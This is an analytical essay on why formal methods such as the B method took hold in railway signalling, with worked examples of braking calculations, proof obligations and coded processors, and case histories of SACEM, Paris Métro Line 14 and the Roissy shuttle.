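# Why formal methods took hold in railway signalling more than in other industries

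## Railway signalling, formal methods and the explanations to be tested

Railway signalling is the equipment that controls when a train may move, how far it may go and how fast. A train cannot steer round an obstacle, and at speed it usually needs more track to stop than its driver can see, so the driver cannot keep it safe by sight alone. Computers began to take over this work in 1978, which raised a new concern because a program can contain a mistake that no test finds. One answer is to prove mathematically that the program has the properties it needs. Formal methods make such proofs possible by specifying, building or checking a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning.

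Researchers have long regarded railways as one of the most fruitful fields for formal methods, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). However, *Some trends in formal methods applications to railway signaling* (Fantechi, 2013) found that industrial use, though rising steadily, did not yet live up to the success stories. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 years of formal methods work at ClearSy, a French engineering company that sells such work, and still called industrial applications exceptions to the general rule. It added that the methods had spread less outside railways than might have been expected. The explanations therefore need to account for why signalling adopted formal methods only partially, and why most other industries adopted them even less.

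### What signalling has to prevent

Signalling guards against collisions between trains, derailments on points (the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another) that are not locked in position, and trains going too fast for the track or for the distance they have left. ClearSy built a mathematical model of the new signalling for New York's Flushing Line to prove that these hazards were ruled out.

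Railway signalling relies mainly on two systems. One is the interlocking, which sets points and signals so that no two trains receive conflicting routes. When a signaller requests a route into platform 3, for example, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is already set and that the track is free, moves the points, locks them, and only then allows the signal to clear. Once the train has passed, the interlocking releases the track for others. Engineers built the first interlockings from mechanical parts in 1843 and began using electrical relays in 1929, so the logic is much older than the computers that now run it.

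Train protection supervises each train's movement. Trackside equipment sends the train its movement authority, which is how far it may go, and an onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop within that distance. On level track with constant braking *b* and remaining distance *d*, that speed is √(2*bd*). With 400 metres left and braking of 0.8 metres per second squared, it is about 25 metres per second, or 91 kilometres an hour. Real systems also allow for gradients and for errors in the train's estimated position. If the train exceeds the calculated limit, the computer applies the brakes.

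Both systems have a safe state they can fall back to without causing harm, in which signals are red and trains are stopped. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its faults lead to that state.

Before any of this equipment enters service, an assessor independent of the developers judges whether it is safe enough. The developers present their argument and evidence to the assessor in a safety case. How much evidence they need depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi's *Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development* describes the SIL as a grade from 0 to 4. The worse the consequences if a component fails, the higher its grade and the stronger the assurance it needs. Interlockings are graded SIL 4. A proof is only ever part of a safety case. Lecomte and colleagues point out that a program cannot reach SIL 4 on its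 own, however it was written, because the hardware it runs on can also fail.

### Three uses that get confused

"The railway uses formal methods" can mean at least three things, and they ask very different amounts of a company.

The most ambitious approach is to prove the program correct as it is built. In the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced, developers begin with an abstract statement of what the program must achieve and replace it, step by step, with something closer to code. For each replacement, called a refinement, a tool generates proof obligations, which are logical statements that the developers must prove before the step counts as correct. In a simplified example, let *r* be the position of the rear of the train ahead and *m* a safety margin. The specification allows the program to set the limit *L* of the following train's movement to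 any value that satisfies *L* ≤ *r* − *m*. A developer refines this to the instruction *L* := *r* − *m* − *e*, where *e* allows for measurement error. The proof obligation is then *r* − *m* − *e* ≤ *r* − *m*, which holds exactly when *e* is not negative. If some other part of the program could make *e* negative, the obligation cannot be proved, and the developer learns of the mistake before anyone has run the code. Lecomte and colleagues report that a real train protection program produces about 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proves 83 per cent of them unaided, and people have to guide it through the rest.

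The example leaves open whether *r* really is the rear of the train ahead. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a case from Alstom, one of the large signalling suppliers, where the B development ensured that the software matched its specification but could not show that the algorithm kept real trains apart. To show this, engineers had to build a second model linking actual train positions to the positions the software had calculated.

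A company can also keep writing software the same way and check the finished design. For an interlocking, this often means model checking. A tool takes a model of the design and a property, such as "no two conflicting routes are ever set together", and automatically checks whether the property holds in every state the model can reach. If it does not, the tool returns a sequence of events that violates it. The signalling engineer need not know any of the mathematics. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes a British tool, SafeCap, that reads the notation signalling engineers already use, hides the proof from them and checks any main-line scheme within minutes. It was in use on live projects, but its developers still had to build a safety case for the tool before it could replace manual checking. Models of a whole signalling system, like the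 one for the Flushing Line, also fall into this category. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, lists such systems analysis as a separate application, but it too lets the supplier write the program as before.

Suppliers also use formal methods to check configuration data. They write one general program and adapt it to each line with tables of track layouts, speed limits and routes, and a wrong entry can cause an accident even if the program is correct. A typical rule says that every signal within an interlocking's territory must have a link to that interlocking. People used to check these rules by hand. Lecomte and colleagues describe the task as checking 100,000 constantly changing items against 1,000 rules, which usually took more than six months. Once somebody has written the rules as logical formulas, a tool can check the data in minutes. When Siemens, another large supplier, first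 tried such a tool on data with deliberate errors, it expected to find three errors, but the tool found four.

The distinction matters because an explanation may fit one use and fail for the other. Building by proof changes programmers' daily work, while data checking changes almost nothing except the length of the checking phase, which is why ClearSy's customers like it. A supplier that has bought a data checker and a supplier that proves every line of its braking software will both say that they use formal methods. Some suppliers will say so with even less justification. In 2020 Rizopoulos, Olsson and colleagues noted in *Research Directions Regarding the Adoption of Formal Methods* that people in the industry sometimes confuse formal methods with semi-formal ones, which use diagrams whose meaning is only partly fixed and which support no proof by themselves.

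### Six explanations, and what would count against them

Writers on the subject offer or imply six reasons why signalling adopted formal methods more widely than other industries: a closed domain, a fail-safe tradition, few suppliers, long-lived assets, demanding operators and assessors who expect formal methods. All six sound reasonable, so each needs to be stated as a claim that could turn out false. A condition is not enough to explain adoption if it also holds somewhere that formal methods never took hold, and it is not necessary if they took hold somewhere without it.

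The first explanation is that railways are a closed domain, where so little can happen that engineers can write down in logic everything that bears on safety. Points lie one way or the other, and a section of track is either occupied or clear. The sources imply this explanation in their descriptions more than they argue for it. ter Beek and colleagues remark that automated metros typically run in a closed environment, and Lecomte and colleagues describe software that fits such a domain, with yes-or-no values for the interlocking, whole numbers for the braking calculation and tables of whole numbers for the track. Even a closed domain can be very large. A station with 300 yes-or-no variables has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and for years general-purpose model checkers could cope only with interlockings for small networks. An industry with an equally closed domain and no interest in proof would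 count against the explanation, and so would widespread proof in an open one. If the explanation is right, engineers who open up the railway domain should also use proof less or use it differently. Satellite positioning offers an early hint of this, because its errors are statistical and engineers have to ask how probable it is that a safety property holds, rather than whether it holds.

Rizopoulos and colleagues name the fail-safe principle as one of the driving forces, on the grounds that signalling must keep trains safe even when parts of it have failed. But aircraft flight controls must also keep working when parts fail, so the need for safety cannot by itself explain the difference between the two industries. A better explanation is that the fail-safe principle reduces what developers have to prove. Because a stopped train is safe, they can establish the safety of a signalling program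 by showing that it never permits a dangerous movement, without also showing that it ever permits a useful one. If this explanation is right, proof should be rare in aircraft software, since an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping, and common wherever a safe state is as easy to reach as on the railway, as in the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If either half of this prediction fails, the explanation would be much weaker. A long safety tradition can also slow the adoption of new methods. Fantechi and colleagues describe signalling as historically reluctant to adopt new technology, especially in the functions that matter most for safety.

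One explanation is that railway signalling has few suppliers. Proof has a high fixed cost, and a company that sells the same product many times can spread it. Lecomte and colleagues report that for years Alstom and Siemens were the two main developers of safety-critical software in B, held much of the world metro market between them, and reused their proven models from one metro to the next. Alstom's Urbalis 400 alone equipped more than 100 metros and a quarter of the market for CBTC, the kind of metro signalling in which trains report their position and receive permission to move by radio. Evidence against this explanation would be concentrated industries that never adopted proof or, better, two suppliers in the same market of which only one adopted it, since concentration cannot explain a difference between them. But specialist firms can also spread the cost without a dominant supplier,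 as ClearSy, Systerel and the Swedish company Prover Technology do by carrying tools and expertise from one railway to another.

Long asset lives should matter for a similar reason, since signalling stays in service for decades and changes slowly, so a proof remains useful. The literature makes only related claims. ter Beek and colleagues describe "very stable technology" as a key aspect of how railways adopted computer control, and Rizopoulos and colleagues relay a report from General Electric's signalling division that a long time to market had left room for experiment. Neither says that decades of service made proof worthwhile. Formal methods are also increasingly used in cloud security and e-commerce, where software changes far faster than on a railway, so long life can hardly be a requirement for all of them. Even within signalling, the explanation fits only one of the uses well. A proof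 built into a braking program may remain useful for thirty years, but data checking became popular because the data kept changing.

Of the six explanations, demand from operators has the most direct testimony behind it. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, attributes B's early concentration in rail transport to the difficult experience of SACEM, a computer system on line A of the Paris regional railway, and to heavy investment in the method by the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the research institute INRETS. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, industry has no particular interest in formal methods unless a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they speed up a process by an order of magnitude. They give the Paris and New York metros as examples of customer requirements. Suppliers that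 adopted proof without a customer asking for it would count against this explanation, as would customers who asked for proof and did not get it. A supplier that kept using B for buyers who never mentioned it would not, because an operator's demand may explain how the practice began without explaining why it lasted.

The remaining explanation is that suppliers use formal proof because the assessors who approve their systems expect it, and because EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, recommends formal methods for the most critical programs. Rizopoulos and colleagues report that some professionals see no other source of demand, a view they reject. The dates fit this explanation poorly, since SACEM entered service in 1989 and the first edition of EN 50128 came into force in 2001. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says that formal methods entered the railway standards because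 of the success stories, and Fantechi and colleagues likewise credit the success of B with influencing EN 50128. If they are right, the expectation began as an effect of adoption. It may still have caused further adoption later, and ter Beek and colleagues write that the standard strengthened an interest that already existed. Evidence against even this weaker claim would be an industry whose standard makes the same recommendation to little effect, or signalling suppliers who regularly satisfy their assessors without any proof. Smart cards offer a test from outside the railways. Their security standard, the Common Criteria, used to require formal methods from level 5+, but a later version required them only from level 6+. If expectation drives use, use at level 5+ should have fallen away after that change.

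Two explanations outside the six could undercut all of them. The first is that the railway may simply have kept its enthusiasts for longer than other industries did. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) describes how programmers at IBM's Hursley laboratory used Z, a mathematical notation and a forerunner of B, on a large commercial product, and how the practice later faded. Two participants attributed the decline to less sympathetic managers and too few internal supporters, some of whom moved to other jobs. The second explanation is that formal methods save money. 4SECURail, a European research project on railway signalling, projected benefits of about five times the cost. But this projection does not show why anyone adopted the methods, and if proof saved so much money in general, we would expect far more of it in other industries. Cost is a better explanation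 for data checking in particular, where a task that had taken six months came to take minutes.

### Why the railway's own successes cannot settle it

The best-known success is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, whose developers used B to build its safety-critical software. All six conditions held there. The line runs in a closed environment, and its trains can stop. One of a small group of suppliers wrote the software, for a line meant to last for decades. The operator had invested in the method and wanted it used, and the people who had to approve the result oversaw the work. Line 14 therefore fits all six explanations equally well, and so would another ten lines like it. They would show that formal methods can work on a metro, which few people doubt, but not why the methods took hold in railway signalling more than in other industries.

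The stories have other weaknesses as evidence. Most come from people who took part. Rizopoulos and colleagues found very few articles on adoption, and most of those reported experience from particular projects. The writers also overlap: Fantechi is an author of the 2013 chapter, the chapter with Ferrari and Gnesi, and the 2026 history, and Lecomte is an author of both the ClearSy paper and that history. Agreement between these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent writers would be. Companies do not publish all their successes, as ter Beek and colleagues observe, and they presumably publish even fewer of their failures.

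Better evidence has to come from cases where only some of the conditions hold. Aircraft software has demanding assessors and long service lives but no safe state equivalent to stopping a train. Cars have a standard that recommends formal methods but no closed domain or single powerful buyer. The most useful comparisons may be within signalling, because adoption there is incomplete. Two suppliers of the same kind of equipment work under the same standard, in the same sort of domain and with the same option of stopping the train. If one proves its software and the other tests it, those shared conditions cannot explain the difference, and the next factors to examine are the customers, the costs and the people.

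Six conditions that may each be present or absent make 64 combinations. Only a few of these have occurred, usually with several conditions changing at once. Such cases can refute a strong claim, such as that a closed domain is enough or that a safe state is necessary, but they cannot show how much each condition contributed, for example that operators account for 40 per cent of the difference and assessors for 20.

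## SACEM in Paris, 1977 to 1989: the first computer trusted to brake trains on a busy line

Line A of the RER, the regional express railway that crosses Paris from west to east, was nearing capacity by the early 1980s. RATP ran a train every two and a half minutes and wanted one every two minutes, raising the flow from 24 trains an hour to 30. The alternative was to build another line. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) describes the closer spacing as incompatible with traditional signalling. Drivers get information from a lineside signal only as they approach it, and engineers have to position the signal to suit the train with the worst brakes on the line. An onboard computer can continuously calculate the speed limit for its own train.

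That computer was part of SACEM, whose French initials stand for a system to help with driving, operation and maintenance. The driver still drove, and SACEM provided the train protection. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, a presentation by Bonvoisin, the head of RATP's safety division, dates the start of development to 1977. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), based on interviews at RATP and the supplier GEC Alsthom, puts the first ideas in 1978 and the start of serious work in 1982. RATP had picked two competing teams, but their designs were so alike that they joined forces. The consortium of GEC Alsthom, Matra Transport and CSEE finished a prototype in 1985. SACEM entered commercial service in August 1988 with trains still at the old spacing, and trains began to run every two minutes in May 1989.

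Craigen and colleagues report GEC Alsthom's claim that SACEM was the first French railway system whose software had a safety-critical role. Chartier calls it the first safety-critical computing system in railways, which goes too far because computers had been running interlockings since 1978.

### From relays to a coded processor

SACEM's designers were used to equipment that was fail-safe for physical reasons. A signalling relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. While current flows through its coil, the magnet holds the contacts closed, and when the current stops, a moving part falls under its own weight and opens them. Engineers wire the circuit so that closed contacts mean permission to proceed. A broken wire, a flat battery or a burnt-out coil then takes that permission away. Makers choose contact materials that resist welding together, because a relay stuck closed could let a train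 proceed when it should stop. Nearly all relay faults therefore turn a signal red.

A processor has no inherently safe way to fail, because electrical interference, which is heavy on a railway, can turn a 0 into a 1 as easily as a 1 into a 0. The corrupted number may be the train's speed or the distance to the train in front. Dehbonei and Mejia of GEC Alsthom wrote in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) that engineers had fully mastered the safety procedures for electronic and electromechanical equipment but had nothing similar for computers.

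The consortium dealt with hardware faults by attaching a check number to every safety-related value. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, which had by then taken over Matra's signalling business, gives the formula:

*X*<sub>C</sub> = −(2<sup>*k*</sup> · *X*<sub>F</sub> mod *A*) + *B*<sub>X</sub> + *D*

Here *X*<sub>F</sub> is the ordinary value, *X*<sub>C</sub> is its check number, and *A* and *k* are constants. *B*<sub>X</sub> is a signature that depends on which variable this is and what the program has done to it, and *D* changes with every calculation cycle. So 2<sup>*k*</sup> · *X*<sub>F</sub> + *X*<sub>C</sub> must leave the same remainder as *B*<sub>X</sub> + *D* when both are divided by *A*.

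A small example shows how this catches errors. Let *A* be 97, 2<sup>*k*</sup> be 128, the signature 40, the date 5 and the value 10. The value times 128 is 1,280, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 97, so the check number is −19 + 40 + 5 = 26. The test adds 1,280 and 26, divides by 97 and gets a remainder of 45, which is correct because it equals the signature plus the date. Any other remainder indicates an error. The remainder would be 76 if interference turned the 10 into an 11, 65 if the processor mistakenly fetched a different variable with signature 60, and 44 if it reused a value from the previous cycle.

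A separate tool computes in advance, from the program's source code, the signatures that a correct run must produce. At the end of every cycle a controller compares them with the signatures the processor produced, and if they differ it switches all outputs to the restrictive state, so the train brakes. This arithmetic check gives the computer the fail-safe behaviour that a relay gets from gravity. The controller consists of inherently fail-safe hardware, and Chartier's diagram of the output stage still includes a safety relay.

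With *A* at 97, about one random error in 97 would go undetected. Siemens's later products used an *A* of around 10<sup>14</sup>, which Dolle says makes the chance of accepting a wrong value about one in 10<sup>14</sup>. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of one dangerous failure in 10<sup>12</sup> hours for the processor alone, and one in 10<sup>9</sup> hours, or about 114,000 years, when transmission between track and train is included. The method needs neither a special processor nor a certified compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), because a compiler's mistake would also produce the wrong signatures.

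However, the signatures could not reveal mistakes in the source code, because the compiler and the signature tool both started from it. If a programmer forgot to allow for the time the brakes take to act, the processor would calculate a stopping distance that was too short, the signatures would match, and the controller would let the train run on. With random hardware faults under control, mistakes in the design of the software were the main danger left.

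### A safety property in one line

Consider a train at 90 km/h, which is 25 metres per second. Suppose the brakes take 2 seconds to act and then slow the train by 1 metre per second every second. These are round figures rather than SACEM's own. The train needs

*v* × reaction time + *v*² / (2 × braking rate) = 25 × 2 + 25² / (2 × 1) = 50 + 312.5 = 362.5 metres

to stop. That distance must fit inside the train's authority to move. If the authority has 400 metres left to run, it fits with 37.5 metres to spare. At 100 km/h the train would need about 441 metres, so the computer must not let it go that fast. A programmer who forgot the reaction time would be 50 metres short at 90 km/h.

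The requirement on the program is then a single sentence: if the train's stopping distance exceeds the distance it is still authorised to travel, the emergency brake is on. Dehbonei and Mejia give an equally short requirement for a train protection system that takes its speed limits from the track, in which the emergency brake is on if the current speed exceeds the maximum allowed speed.

The requirement can be this short because a stopped train is safe. It never has to forbid braking, so even a program that kept the brakes on permanently would satisfy it.

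A proof of this sentence still assumes that the numbers are correct. If the real braking rate is 0.8 m/s² rather than 1, the train needs 441 metres to stop from 90 km/h instead of 362.5, and no proof about the program will reveal the error. SACEM had to handle two types of train with different brakes, and Craigen and colleagues counted 500 fixed parameters in the software. They also report that the notation used for the later formal check could not express real-time constraints, so the developers could examine these only by simulation. In the example, the train travels 50 of the 362.5 metres during the reaction time, and confidence in that part would have depended on simulation.

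### The late formal check

The suppliers were already using proof when RATP asked for more of it. Pierre Chapront, a senior signalling manager at GEC Alsthom, told Craigen and colleagues that he had made the decision to use some kind of formalism. The technology was entirely new, the amount of software worried him, and he knew that nobody could test it exhaustively. Around 1980 he came across the work of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In Hoare's method, engineers write a precondition and a postcondition for each procedure in a program, and prove that if the precondition holds when the procedure starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. A procedure that calculates stopping distance might have the precondition that the braking rate is greater than zero, and the postcondition that the result is no smaller than the value given by the formula above.

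Such a proof shows only that the software meets its postconditions, which SACEM's engineers wrote by hand. They ended up with three sets of proven software and did not know whether these were consistent with one another. Testing was also extensive and included 600 operating scenarios. Yet according to Bonvoisin (2016), tests on the railway itself revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended.

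Craigen and colleagues write that RATP then wanted to "validate the validation", but Dehbonei and Mejia write that the certification authorities asked for the extra check. Both accounts may be right, because RATP was responsible for certifying the safety of the systems it bought and sat with SNCF and outside experts on a ten-person committee set up for SACEM.

A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, did the check without software tools. They wrote a new mathematical specification of what the program should do and refined it step by step towards the code. They also worked upwards from the existing code, using its procedure headers and their Hoare conditions to describe in more abstract terms what each part did. The team compared the two descriptions where they met. Dehbonei and Mejia report that the postconditions derived from the new specification were more adequate and more complete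 than the old ones, so the earlier proofs had established less than they needed to.

Accounts differ on the notation. It was Z according to Bonvoisin, Dmitrieva (2014) in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, and her employer's later histories, but B according to Craigen and colleagues and Dehbonei and Mejia. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who took part in the work, developed both notations, and ter Beek and colleagues date his introduction of B to the early 1990s, after SACEM had entered service. The team probably used an intermediate form between Z and B, which later writers called by whichever name they knew better. The team used it to describe a program that already existed. On Line 14, developers derived the program from its specification, and Dolle counts that as the first industrial use of the B method.

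The number of errors is also uncertain. Bonvoisin's presentation reports about 20 unsafe scenarios, found and corrected before service began in 1989. Dolle reports about 20 design errors, Craigen and colleagues 15 to 20 "differences", and Dmitrieva 10 unsafe bugs that testing had missed. Dmitrieva's ten could be the dangerous ones among Craigen's 15 to 20, since a difference between two specifications need not be dangerous, but Bonvoisin describes all 20 or so as unsafe. "Before service" could mean before August 1988 or only before the closer spacing of May 1989. The earlier date seems likelier, since RATP spent about 18 months checking the system after the developers had completed and tested it in March 1986. Bonvoisin does not describe any of the scenarios, so outsiders cannot judge how close they came to a collision.

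The figures for the software's size are further apart. Craigen and colleagues report 15,000 lines of Modula-2 code, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical and verified. Bonvoisin, in a presentation, reports more than 60,000 lines, also in Modula-2. The two may have counted different parts of the system. The 9,000 verified lines would be 60 per cent of the smaller total but at most 15 per cent of the larger. GEC Alsthom said it had limited formal proof to the main functions even within the verified part.

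The formal work took 120,000 hours according to Craigen and colleagues, or about 13 hours for each verified line of code. Dolle calls it very costly for RATP. Craigen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the formal methods had not raised the overall cost, because RATP accepted the results as part of certification. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with GEC Alsthom's answer to their questionnaire that it had saved nothing on testing. Craigen and colleagues also concede that they had no cost figures.

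RATP got some benefit from the money it spent. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation, but that record comes from the operator itself and doesn't show what would have happened without the check. The errors found before service are better evidence, because the software had already been through a full validation.

### What the fail-safe tradition explains

The fail-safe tradition only partly explains the demand for proof. It gave RATP a high standard for the computer, and the coded processor met that standard for hardware. But the tradition concerns broken components. Relay circuits can also contain logic errors that send two trains towards each other, even when the relays themselves are fail-safe, and railways had long accepted that risk without asking for mathematical proof.

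The people involved gave other reasons. Chapront worried about the amount of new software and the impossibility of testing it fully. RATP had seen unsafe behaviour on its own track after validation was supposed to be over. Any industry moving safety functions into software at the time could have had either problem. The dates also suggest that the fail-safe tradition was not enough to create the demand for proof. Computers had entered interlockings under that tradition in 1978, yet ter Beek and colleagues trace the adoption of formal methods in safety-critical software to the early 1990s.

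The option of stopping the train does more to explain why proof was feasible, because it reduced the central requirement to a sentence that engineers could write down, agree on and compare with the code. GEC Alsthom's next project, KVS, helps to separate the effect of this option from that of the fail-safe tradition. KVS was a speed control system for SNCF's main lines that read speed information from beacons between the rails and applied the emergency brake if the driver went too fast. Craigen and colleagues describe it as not fail-safe, because the driver remained fully responsible and the system was only a safety net. GEC Alsthom still used B for it, and so applied proof to a system that could stop the train but did not have to be fail-safe. This is one case, and the company had other motives, including the hope that formal methods would help it sell abroad. It also gave up part of the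 proof to meet its deadlines, which suggests that the pressure to finish a proof was weaker on KVS than on SACEM.

The proof took 120,000 hours of work even though the requirement was short. Much of that work went into reconstructing what existing code was supposed to do, which developers can avoid if they write a program with proof in mind.

Stopping trains, the railway's safe state, also reduces service. At full capacity SACEM allowed line A to carry 60,000 passengers an hour, so each minute at a standstill removes room for 1,000. With trains two minutes apart, one that stops for three minutes delays the next. The coded processor adds to these stops by design, since it brakes the train whenever its signatures fail to match, even if the corrupted number would have done no harm. Stopping also doesn't protect against every hazard. Chartier names stopping all trains and cutting the traction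 power as the main safety measure in signalling, where the dangers are collision and derailment. His list of hazards for the railway as a whole includes fire and panic, which a full train standing in a tunnel can make worse.

Stopped trains eventually have to move again, sometimes with equipment that still does not work. SACEM had to accommodate trains whose equipment had failed or that had never been fitted with it, and to switch between signals in the cab and signals beside the track. The one-line requirement does not cover these cases, because it does not require trains to move. RATP's testers found many anomalies in the specification, and they told Craigen and colleagues that the main problem was specifying these degraded modes.

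## Paris Métro Line 14 and the products that reused its method

Line 14 has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998, so nobody on board could make up for a mistake in the braking software. Matra Transport International, which Siemens later took over, supplied the train control for the project, which RATP called Météor. Unlike the team that had checked SACEM, Matra's engineers started from a specification and used the B method to prove each step towards the code.

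### A toy program in B

Take two trains running one behind the other, with positions in metres from the start of the line. A developer using B begins with an abstract machine. It has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement that must be true at the start and stay true after every operation. The toy needs two variables: *rear*, the position of the back of the leading train, and *limit*, the point up to which the following train may run. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the invariant is

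*limit* ≤ *rear* − 50

If *rear* starts at 1,000 and *limit* at 900, the invariant holds with 50 metres to spare.

One operation moves the leading train forward by *d* metres, so that *rear* becomes *rear* + *d*. The tool generates a proof obligation that the move preserves the invariant, which means that if *limit* ≤ *rear* − 50, then *limit* ≤ *rear* + *d* − 50. This is true as long as *d* is not negative. It can fail if the leader rolls backwards, so the developer has to add the precondition *d* ≥ 0. Somebody then has to make sure that real trains do not roll back, or widen the margin to allow for it.

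Another operation extends the follower's limit. Suppose the developer writes that *limit* becomes *limit* + 100. The obligation is then that if *limit* ≤ *rear* − 50, then *limit* + 100 ≤ *rear* − 50. This can't be proved, because from the starting position the limit would move to 1,000, the back of the leading train. A sound version allows any new limit from the current one up to *rear* − 50. The invariant guarantees that at least one such value exists, and every permitted choice preserves the invariant.

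That version deliberately leaves open which value to choose. Lecomte and colleagues describe the top-level specification of real train protection software as equally open. If the specification already contained the algorithm, the developers would only be proving that they had copied it correctly.

The developer now refines the machine. A real program has only a measurement of *rear*, called *meas*, which may be wrong by up to 10 metres, so the developer writes down the link between the two as *meas* − 10 ≤ *rear*. The new instruction adds 100 to *limit* if *limit* + 100 ≤ *meas* − 60, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The proof obligation is to show that the abstract operation allows every result of this instruction. If the instruction extends the limit, the new value is at most *meas* − 60, which is at most *rear* − 50. If it leaves the limit unchanged, the result is also allowed, because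 the abstract operation can keep the present value.

If the developer had forgotten the measurement error, the test would have been *limit* + 100 ≤ *meas* − 50. With the leader's rear at 1,000, a measurement of 1,008 and a limit of 855, the program would have extended the limit to 955, which is 5 metres inside the margin. The obligation would therefore have been unprovable, whereas testers can easily miss a 5-metre error that occurs only with a rare combination of values.

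On a real project, the developers repeat such steps until the instructions are simple enough for a tool to translate into an ordinary programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada.

### What the proof does not cover

The toy program is safe only if 50 metres is enough and the position measurement is accurate to within 10 metres. If the wheels slip and the measured position is wrong by 70 metres, the program may let the following train go far enough to hit the one ahead, even though the proof is still valid.

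A specification can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. *The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) describes a train protection program that engineers had reconstructed from older wired circuits. They proved all of it, but the trains could not stop precisely at stations because the specification did not ensure that they would. Abrial's *Formal Methods* accordingly makes correctness by construction depend on properly relating the requirements to the formal model. Alstom tried to close the same gap by building a separate model of real train positions, because its B proof covered only the software.

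The proof also does not cover everything that runs on the computer. *The B Method*, a set of training slides, limits B to functional logic in a single task, without operating-system functions or direct input and output. The translator, the compiler and the processor can introduce errors after the proof is finished. To deal with such errors, Siemens's design for the Roissy airport shuttle translated the B model into Ada twice and ran the result on a coded processor of the SACEM type, according to *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, slides for a 2005 conference.

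Even the proofs depend partly on people. When the tool cannot find a proof, engineers may give it extra mathematical rules, and a false rule could lead it to accept a false statement as proved. Lecomte and colleagues put the number of added rules in a typical train protection program at 3,000. The tool proved 85 per cent of these automatically, and people had to prove the rest. The Roissy team added only 290 rules and validated 20 of them entirely by hand.

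### What Matra built, and who vouches for it

Engineers had used B to produce working railway software before Line 14, but on a much smaller scale. The abstract of an early conference paper, *Error-free software development for critical systems using the B-Methodology*, describes a subway speed control of about 3,000 lines of code and the KVS train speed control of about 1,500.

Line 14 was nearly thirty times the size of the larger one. Its critical software had three parts: one on the trains, one for each section of track and one for the whole line. Together they located trains, supervised speed, issued movement authorities, applied the brakes and dealt with the interlocking and the platform doors. Lecomte and colleagues count over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 of Ada. *The B Method* gives 107,000 lines of B, 87,000 of Ada and 29,000 proofs. ter Beek and colleagues give over 115,000 lines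 of B and 27,800 proof obligations. These small differences may come from counting different versions or from including comments in only some of the counts.

According to ter Beek and colleagues, the tool proved more than 90 per cent of the proof obligations automatically, leaving 8.1 per cent, or about 2,250, for people to work on. Matra then skipped unit tests, which check each small component separately, for the proven software, but still tested the components together and the system as a whole. This was risky for a first project of this size, since a flaw in the proof process would have affected components that nobody had tested individually.

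The developer, the operator and the toolmaker all report that the method worked. Essamé and Dollé (2006), writing for the developer in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, report that reviews and development tests found all the errors in the B software, and that tests on site found none. They do not say how many errors there were. Bonvoisin, for the operator, said in 2016 that the software had never needed modification since it entered service. Lecomte and colleagues, for the toolmaker ClearSy, make the broadest claim, that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, whether in functional validation, in integration, on site or in operation. This is consistent with the developer's account only if the development tests that found errors came before the end of the proof, which Essamé and Dollé leave unclear. Claude Hennebert, an RATP official, was slightly more reserved in April 1998, six months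 before the line opened, when he called the software "almost perfect the first time" (quoted in ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, 2024).

All these witnesses had a stake in B. Still, an error that stopped trains or let them come too close would have been hard to hide for long on a busy driverless line. The customer's agreement with the supplier is also some evidence, since a customer has good reason to complain. It is less certain how much of the success was due to B. Lecomte, who works for the toolmaker, attributes it to the large effort spent on the system level before anyone wrote the software specification. A conventional project that took the same care at that stage might also have done well, but nobody built one for comparison.

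### Roissy and New York

Siemens also used the method for the shuttle that connects the terminals of Roissy airport, outside Paris. The program was bigger than Line 14's, with 184,000 lines of B (ter Beek and colleagues say 183,000) and 158,000 of Ada. It generated about 43,600 proof obligations, of which people had to prove only 3.3 per cent manually, or about 1,440. There were over 50 per cent more obligations than for Line 14, but about a third fewer manual proofs.

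Better tools probably account for much of this. Siemens had written software that refined models automatically by applying stock rules. One rule takes a set of occupied track blocks, which is convenient for reasoning, and replaces it with a table of true-or-false values that a computer can handle easily. The tools produced 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. Siemens accepted generated code that ran about 10 per cent less efficiently in return for much cheaper development.

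One property from the Roissy model illustrates what the engineers were proving. If the detection inputs mark a block as occupied, the block must be in the program's set of occupied blocks. The property does not require the converse, so a program that never let a train move could satisfy it, just as it could satisfy SACEM's braking requirement.

At Roissy, the abstract model took 55 per cent of the labour and the concrete model 24 per cent, with the rest going on preparation, management and finishing. Proof took up 29 per cent of the work on the abstract model and 46 per cent of the work on the concrete one, or about 27 per cent of the whole project. Analysing documents and resolving questions about them took another 18 per cent. A company using B would therefore need to budget for much more than proving theorems.

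Siemens subcontracted the B development to ClearSy, according to ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*. The paper also gives larger totals for two computers together, with about 322,000 lines of B, 237,000 lines of critical Ada and 75,000 proofs. The B total includes comments, but that does not explain the extra proofs. The conference slides date from 2005, two years before the line opened, and may cover less of the software or an earlier version of it.

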